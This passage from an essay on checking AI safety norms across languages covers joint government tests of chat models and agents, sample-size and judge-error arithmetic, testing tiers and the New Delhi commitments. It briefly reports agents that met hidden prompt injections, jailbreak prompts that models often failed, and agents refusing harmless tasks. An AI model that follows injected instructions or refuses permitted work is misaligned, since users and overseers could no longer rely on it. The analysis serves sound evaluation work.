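OpenAI's published policy comes close to three of these. Its *Model Spec* lists principles for every use of its models, including a ban on helping with severe harms such as terrorism and mass surveillance. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) adds that local versions of ChatGPT and its other consumer products may change the language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must say what kind of information is missing and why.

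But the policy has gaps. OpenAI encourages but does not require businesses that build products on its models to follow the additional rules. The limits on local versions include an exception for legal compliance, so a government could still have information removed as long as users were told. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. It also describes local versions mainly as something governments and institutions have asked for, which is not the same as consent from the people who will use them.

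Other researchers put more weight on that consent. Zahraei and colleagues take no position on whether models should express local values, but they object that developers are already deciding this without asking the affected communities. Anthropic accepts that deciding how Claude's values should vary would mean weighing the views of each language's speakers. Keleg recommends asking Arabic speakers in different regions what they want from a model, instead of assuming, for example, that they all want to discuss religion with it.

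Intention is the least convincing of the four conditions. A model may pick up good Korean manners from ordinary Korean text without any developer intending it, and a censor's changes are intentional. Resck and colleagues think that adapting to the language is often appropriate when users have not said who they are, whether or not anyone designed the adaptation. A more reasonable condition would be that developers review the differences they find and either keep or correct them.

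It is hard to establish whether speakers of a language endorse a difference, because they disagree with one another. A survey of Arabic speakers that reached mostly Egyptians would be poor evidence of what Moroccans want, and an average would hide the disagreement within each country. Developers could reduce the problem by letting people choose how the model responds. For example, a Hindi speaker who wants blunt criticism of a business plan should be able to get it by asking.

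Speakers' choice is a weaker justification for a difference when the consequences fall on someone else. Most speakers of a language might prefer a model that never contradicts a husband's account of a quarrel, but they can't accept that risk on behalf of a woman whose husband is violent. A model therefore has to meet the minimum standard before speakers' endorsement counts, and that standard has to protect people whom the majority would overlook.

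## Checking an agreed norm in every language

Suppose that Kenya and several other states agree with AI developers that models must not write messages inciting violence against an ethnic group. This is a behaviour norm, a rule on how models should respond in a class of cases. One developer sends its model 1,000 such requests in English, finds almost no failures and announces that the model keeps the norm. Someone who uses the model in Swahili can rely on the announcement only if this argument works:

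1. The model keeps the norm in English.
2. A model's behaviour carries over from one language to another.
3. So the model keeps the norm in Swahili.

The second premise is not true in general. Llama-3.1-8B refused harmful requests far less often in low-resource languages, while several Grok models were less safe in English than in any other language tested. A model's English result therefore cannot be assumed to be its best or worst case.

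Behaviour does carry over for some models and languages, so the developer could make the narrower assumption that this model keeps this norm in Swahili if it keeps it in English. But the developer would have to test the model in Swahili to check this, and the English result would then add very little.

### What a state loses if only English counts

Kenya is a non-frontier state, meaning it has no developer of the most advanced models and relies on models from elsewhere. It can't retrain those models, so agreements like this one are among its few ways to influence them. It may have given up something to get the agreement, such as a stricter law of its own. If developers honour the norm only in English, the agreement mostly protects people in other countries and Kenyans who are comfortable writing in English.

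The government might not notice, because officials who negotiated in English would probably test the model in English and see it refuse. Without test results in Swahili, they would have no evidence to show the developer when citizens complained.

The state also loses some of its say over what the norm means. "Inciting violence" is vague until someone writes test cases and decides which answers fail. If every case is in English, the people who write them decide what counts as incitement in Kenya, perhaps without knowing the local slurs and rumours that matter most there.

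Some differences between languages are justified, so answers under the norm need not be identical. But the parties should agree on those differences before testing starts. Otherwise a developer could explain away any failure as cultural adaptation.

### Two models in ten languages

Government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK have already tested models together in ten languages: English, Cantonese, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Persian, Swahili and Telugu. Vij and colleagues report that these bodies translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2.

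A full set contained 699 prompts per language. Of these, 251 were attempts to get round the model's safeguards, 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some languages had only part of the set; Cantonese, for example, had 148 prompts.

People judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's (the published results don't show which is which). Results in every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of those in English. A gap of that size can still mean many more failures, since a fall from 95% to 85% acceptable would triple them, from 5% to 15%.

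The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, including in Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of training text. Both models were weakest against attempts to get round their safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of them gave acceptable responses to only about half of these prompts. The two models' results in Swahili differed by up to 31 percentage points, so Kenya could have learned little about one model from a good result for the other.

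Privacy was the exception, with English scoring about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below it for the other. With at most 148 privacy prompts per language, chance could easily produce the smaller gap, especially because English is being compared with the best of several languages. The larger gap is less likely to be due to chance. Testers noticed that English answers often opened with a warning about privacy and then helped anyway.

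The test took place in early 2025, mostly with a single run and few reviewers per language, and its organisers were more interested in the method than in the scores. The test is therefore better evidence of how to check a norm than of how today's models behave.

### What changed when the models became agents

Later in 2025 the same network tested AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were harmful in themselves, while in others the agent was given a harmless task but came across a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, or had to notice that it was about to reveal a password.

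| | Chat test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 10 | 9 (Hindi added, Cantonese and Malay dropped) |
| Size per language | Up to 699 prompts | 156 tasks |
| Average pass rate of each model | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
| English compared with other languages | Usually slightly better, but worse on privacy | Slightly better overall, but only because of one model |
| Machine judges | 1 | 2 |
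| Highest disagreement between judge and people | 18.9% | 36% for one judge, 41% for the other |

An agent could fail a task by doing harm, but also by refusing a harmless task or being unable to work the tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in this kind of breakdown, so the agents' low pass rates don't mean that they did harm in more than half of the tasks. A norm about agents would need to score harm and incompetence separately, because a developer would fix them in different ways.

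Translation also became harder. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the agent could fail no matter how safe it was. One of the two models also often replied in the wrong language, and it answered Telugu tasks in Telugu only about half the time.

With 156 tasks per language and pass rates of about 40%, the agent test can reliably detect only differences between languages of about 15 percentage points or more. The lack of a consistent English advantage therefore doesn't show that the agents were equally safe in all nine languages.

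### How many prompts are enough

Suppose the developer now tests its model in Swahili and finds no failures at all in 300 prompts. If the true failure rate is *f* and the prompts are independent, the chance of such a clean result is:

(1 − *f*)³⁰⁰

When *f* is 1%, this comes to about 5%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For any test with no failures, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, which gives 3% for 100 prompts and 0.1% for 3,000.

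This limit applies only to Swahili, to this version of the model and to requests like those in the test. It does not cover Somali, or Swahili mixed with English if the test used only standard Swahili. It may also be too high, because a 1% failure rate would still produce 1,000 harmful answers a year if people sent the model 100,000 such requests in that time.

The prompts also have to be independent, and 300 prompts often aren't. Suppose the set contains 30 topics with ten variations on each, and that results within a topic have a correlation of 0.3. The number of independent prompts is then roughly:

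300 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 81

The limit rises from 1% to nearly 4%. A tester who wants a tighter limit should add new topics before adding more variations.

Comparing two languages takes a different calculation. Suppose the model gives acceptable answers to a proportion *p*₁ of prompts in English and *p*₂ in Swahili. The number of prompts needed in each language is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

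The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For 95% and 85%, the formula gives 137 prompts, and a slightly more exact version gives 140. Detecting smaller differences takes far more prompts.

| Acceptable in English | Acceptable in the other language | Prompts per language |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | About 140 |
| 95% | 90% | About 430 |
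| 95% | 93% | About 2,200 |

These figures apply when the two sets of prompts are unrelated. If testers use the same prompts in both languages and the model tends to fail on the same ones, they need fewer prompts.

Testing many languages also creates false alarms. If nine languages are all exactly as safe as English and testers compare each one with English at the usual 5% significance level, there is up to a 37% chance that at least one will look different. An agreement that penalised developers for every significant gap would therefore penalise some of them for chance differences. Testers can avoid this by repeating the test with new prompts in any language that appears to fail.

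### When the judge gets it wrong

Few states could pay people to read every answer, so most large tests rely on a machine judge. In the chat test, the judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 5% or less in four of the ten languages. Japanese has far more text online than Telugu, so testers can't assume that a judge is reliable in every well-resourced language.

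The judge and the reviewers disagreed most often about answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, the user had a lock of another person's hair and asked about testing its DNA. The model explained what a usable sample required and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, while the reviewers rejected it because it made the test easier to carry out.

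A judge's errors can create a difference between languages where none exists. Let *f* be the true failure rate, *s* the share of real failures that the judge catches and *w* the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. The measured failure rate is:

*sf* + *w*(1 − *f*)

Suppose the model fails on 5% of prompts in both English and Telugu, and the judge catches every failure. In English the judge makes no mistakes, so the measured failure rate is 5%. In Telugu the judge also flags 10% of acceptable answers, so the measured rate is 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95, or 14.5%. The model seems almost three times worse in Telugu, although its true failure rate is the same in both languages.

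The opposite error is more dangerous. If the true failure rate in Telugu were 15% and the judge caught only a third of the failures, the measured rate would be 5%, the same as in English, and nobody would have a reason to investigate. In the agent test, the judges were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both judges were stricter. A correction that worked in one language could therefore make the results worse in another.

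The disagreement rate alone doesn't show which way the results are wrong. A judge that misses five failures in 100 answers and wrongly flags five good ones disagrees with people 10% of the time but still reports the right number of failures. In Japanese, the disagreement rate was 18.9%, so the judge could have shifted the overall result by up to 18.9 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the gap between English and the other languages that the test was trying to measure. The published scores use the human verdicts, so they don't have this problem.

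Disagreement may have risen from the chat test to the agent test partly because the procedure improved. After feedback from the earlier round, the organisers of the agent test kept the machine's verdicts off the reviewers' main sheet to avoid influencing them. If reviewers in the chat test could see the machine's verdicts, some may have gone along with them, and the true disagreement in that test would have been higher than 18.9%.

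A tester can save money without trusting the judge completely. In the Telugu example with a 5% failure rate, the judge would flag 145 of 1,000 answers. Native speakers could read those 145 and find that only 50 were real failures, then read 200 of the remaining 855 to look for failures the judge missed. They would check for both kinds of error by reading 345 answers, about a third of the total.

### Choosing prompts and languages

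Testers can translate prompts from English or ask local people to write new ones, and most translate. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, examined 51 multilingual benchmarks (sets of tests) covering 219 languages. They counted each language version of a benchmark separately and found that 56% were translated from English and 36% were written in the language itself.

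Translated prompts make it easier to compare languages, despite occasional mistranslations, but they can miss local concerns. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, give the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in many Western countries. For the norm on incitement, a reasonable compromise would be to use a shared set of translated prompts to test whether the model treats languages alike, and a local set written by Kenyans to test whether the norm works on the cases that worry them.

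Locally written safety tests are scarce. Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*. Local authors had written eight of them entirely in the languages concerned, and another 25 mixed several methods. Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focused on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten that tested general ability. Researchers evidently know how to collect test material in these languages, but they have rarely done so to test safety.

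Mustafa and Wu call this "evaluation scarcity" and distinguish it from shortages of training text and of institutions. The distinction is useful because a language can have one of these problems without the others. Bengali, Arabic and Indonesian have locally written safety tests because institutions in those regions invested in them, while Central Asian languages remain largely absent from such tests.

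There is often very little evidence even for the languages that benchmarks cover. Uppadhyay and colleagues report that 36% of languages appear in only one dataset, although their count (48 out of 219) works out to 22%. Public tests also become less reliable over time. A model that has learned from the English version of a test may do better on the translation too, and its score would then overstate how well it handles new requests. States would therefore need to keep some prompts private and replace them regularly.

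No test programme can cover all of the world's 7,000 or so languages in depth. The July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers for tests of weapons and cyberattack risks:

| Tier | Languages | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, presence of dangerous groups, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources | Full |
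| 2 | Additional languages | Basic |
| 3 | Low-resource languages | A minimum safety floor and targeted research |

Tiers are sensible, but these criteria could give the weakest protection to the languages in which models are least reliable. Low-resource languages are more likely to be placed in the third tier, and several studies found the largest refusal gaps in these languages. The brief partly addresses this by recommending that tests of deliberate attempts to get round safeguards cover more languages, since an attacker can use any language.

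The brief doesn't specify how many prompts the minimum floor requires or who assigns languages to tiers. An agreement between states would need to settle both. A fair starting point would be to guarantee every party at least the floor in each language that a large share of its people use, and to state the number of prompts and the pass mark. Kenya could then ask for Swahili to move up a tier, and might get support from Tanzania and Uganda.

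### The model and the product

Developers often add filters to a chatbot that check requests to the model and its answers, and these filters may also work less well outside English. The Frontier Model Forum notes that it is unclear how much of the loss of safety in other languages comes from the model and how much from the filters, and recommends testing the two separately.

An invented example shows how the two can combine:

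| | English | Amharic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers from the model alone | 5% | 20% |
| Share of these that the filter blocks | 90% | 30% |
| Harmful answers that reach the user | 0.5% | 14% |

The model is four times worse in Amharic than in English, but the product, which includes the filter, is 28 times worse. Testing only the model would badly understate the gap between Amharic and English speakers, while a test of the product alone would reveal the gap without showing that the filter was responsible for most of it.

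The result that matters for a norm depends on how people access the model. Most citizens use the finished chatbot, but a local company may build a service on the underlying model without the developer's filters. The norm should therefore state whether it applies to the model, the product or both. Testers need to repeat their checks when a developer changes only the filter, even if the model's name stays the same.

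### What the New Delhi commitments promise

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments are the closest thing to an international promise on multilingual testing. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced them at a summit on 19 February 2026. Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket.

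The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments consist of two commitments. The first concerns anonymised data on how people use AI. Under the second, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", companies will work with governments and local organisations to develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise for testing in underrepresented languages and cultures, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). The companies keep "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies".

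The commitments are not legally binding. Vaishnaw called them voluntary in the speech, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). The news accounts mention no list of languages, pass mark, deadline or penalty.

The companies' pledge on languages is also weaker than their pledge on usage data. Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*, reports that they pledged to publish usage statistics but only to collaborate on multilingual testing. A company could meet the testing pledge by helping to build a test in Hausa, without ever publishing its own model's results.

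Some descriptions make the commitment sound stronger than that. Bhatia and colleagues call it a clear but nonbinding requirement for companies to test their models in many languages. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's briefing, describes it as ensuring that safety testing extends to multilingual abilities. The wording that IANS reports commits companies to develop the means of testing, and it concerns how effective AI systems are in different languages. Effectiveness is not the same as safety, since a model that writes Hausa well may also be able to write persuasive incitement in it.

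The commitment still gives a government some leverage. If a signatory refused to help with a Swahili test, Kenya could point to the signatory's public promise. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan (2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*) that any commitments were a good sign and might lead to binding agreements. Binding agreements look unlikely to come from these summits soon, since the US delegation opposed global oversight of AI. The New Delhi Declaration, a separate document that 88 or 89 countries and organisations endorsed, is also nonbinding.

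A state can set the missing terms without waiting for a treaty. If its education ministry buys chatbot licences for schools, the ministry can specify in the contract which languages the developer must test, how many prompts it must use, what counts as a pass and when it must publish the results. A small country has limited bargaining power, but several that share a language could buy together.

### Who can run the tests

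A developer that tests its own model has an interest in the result, so states would want to check the result independently. Taking part in an international test doesn't necessarily give them the means to do so. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied 12 African projects and the role of every member in the network's three joint tests. They distinguished control over what to test from control over the computers, data, funding and access to models that a test needs.

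Kenya's role grew from one test to the next. In the chat test, its researchers labelled and analysed the Swahili answers. In the agent test, they also wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring tools, and there is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the tests. Kenya was able to include its own concerns in the test, but on the evidence available it still depended on others to find out how the models handled them.

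Canada also has no documented runs, so national wealth can't be the whole explanation, though Canada may have chosen its role. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU each ran some tests. The organisers of a joint test partly decide how the work is divided, and they could change this by giving each member direct access to the models and letting it lead part of the work, as Adan and colleagues recommend.

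The machine judges in the agent test made the most errors in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, had no institute in the test. This doesn't prove that the lack of local control caused the errors, since these languages may be harder for the judges. But the people best placed to notice such errors had little control over the scoring.

The African projects that designed their own tests but relied on others for the resources to run them were at most partly independent. This is partly a matter of definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. But relying on others is also a practical problem. Several projects used free computing credits from technology companies, which expire, and a norm needs checking again whenever a developer releases a new model.

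Independence can be fairly cheap, though. A Ugandan group, Sunbird AI, used a grant to pay for about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips for one speech-recognition study. A South African team that tested models on local languages used its university's hardware, some rented computing and volunteers. Free software also helps. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) builds its tests of Indian languages and culture on an open platform from the UK's AI Security Institute. It scores answers in two layers because machine judges are expensive at scale and keywords alone are too crude for many multilingual answers.

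Governments seem more willing to start projects in this area than to write rules about it. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that cultural and linguistic diversity was one of the few subjects on which more countries had government-led initiatives than active policy frameworks. One of its examples is Singapore, whose SEA-LION models support 13 languages of the region. Such projects build the local expertise needed for testing, even if their main purpose is to provide better AI.

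Some norms will remain hard for most states to check. To test whether a model helps with biological weapons in Swahili, a reviewer needs to know both biology and Swahili very well. The prompts may also contain dangerous details, and export-control laws can restrict who sees them. For such norms, a state may have to rely on a trusted institute abroad, but it could still supply native speakers with security clearance and insist on seeing the results for its own languages.

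### Can anyone afford it?

Developers could object that this testing would cost too much, since every language needs prompts, reviewers and a check on the machine judge, and the work must be repeated for each new model. They would be right if full tests were required in all 7,000 languages.

A rough calculation gives the work needed to meet a smaller demand. Suppose a basic test has 300 prompts, a native speaker takes ten minutes to write or adapt each one, and two reviewers each spend three minutes judging every answer. Writing takes 50 hours and judging takes 30, for a total of 80 hours per language. For 100 languages, that is 8,000 hours, or between four and five years of full-time work for one person. Testing a new model with the same prompts would take another 3,000 hours. For all 7,000 languages, the first test alone would take more than 300 years of work, even if testers could find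 enough reviewers.

These figures are invented, and they leave out management, training and secure handling of dangerous material. Even if they were several times too low, the cost for 100 languages would still be small for a company that spends billions on computing. Sending the prompts to the model costs little by comparison, and Zhang and colleagues collected about 1.9 million responses for a single study.

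For the lowest tier, testers could start with an even smaller test, sending 50 varied prompts in each language and investigating further if five or more answers are harmful. A true failure rate of 20% would trigger an investigation 98% of the time, and a rate of 2% would do so only about 0.3% of the time. But a rate of 10% would be missed more than 40% of the time. This test detects high failure rates with few prompts but misses many moderate ones, so it suits a minimum standard but not a claim that a model is as safe in Somali as in English.

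States with a common language can also share the work. Kenya and Tanzania need only one core set of Swahili prompts, with some local additions for each country. Both can use the same machine judge, once people have checked it in Swahili.

Deciding who should pay for the tests is harder. The developer is the obvious candidate because it profits from the model, but it shouldn't choose the reviewers or decide whether to publish the results. Funding independent tests through a levy on developers would avoid this problem, as long as the levy was small enough that they didn't drop less profitable languages. A company that had to pass an expensive test in Somali might stop supporting the language, and Somali speakers would then avoid the model's risks but lose a useful service.

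If nobody will pay for even the 50 prompts, the developer can still tell users that it has not checked the norm in their language. The government would then know it had no evidence that the model follows the norm in that language, and could decide whether to use the model in its hospitals and schools.
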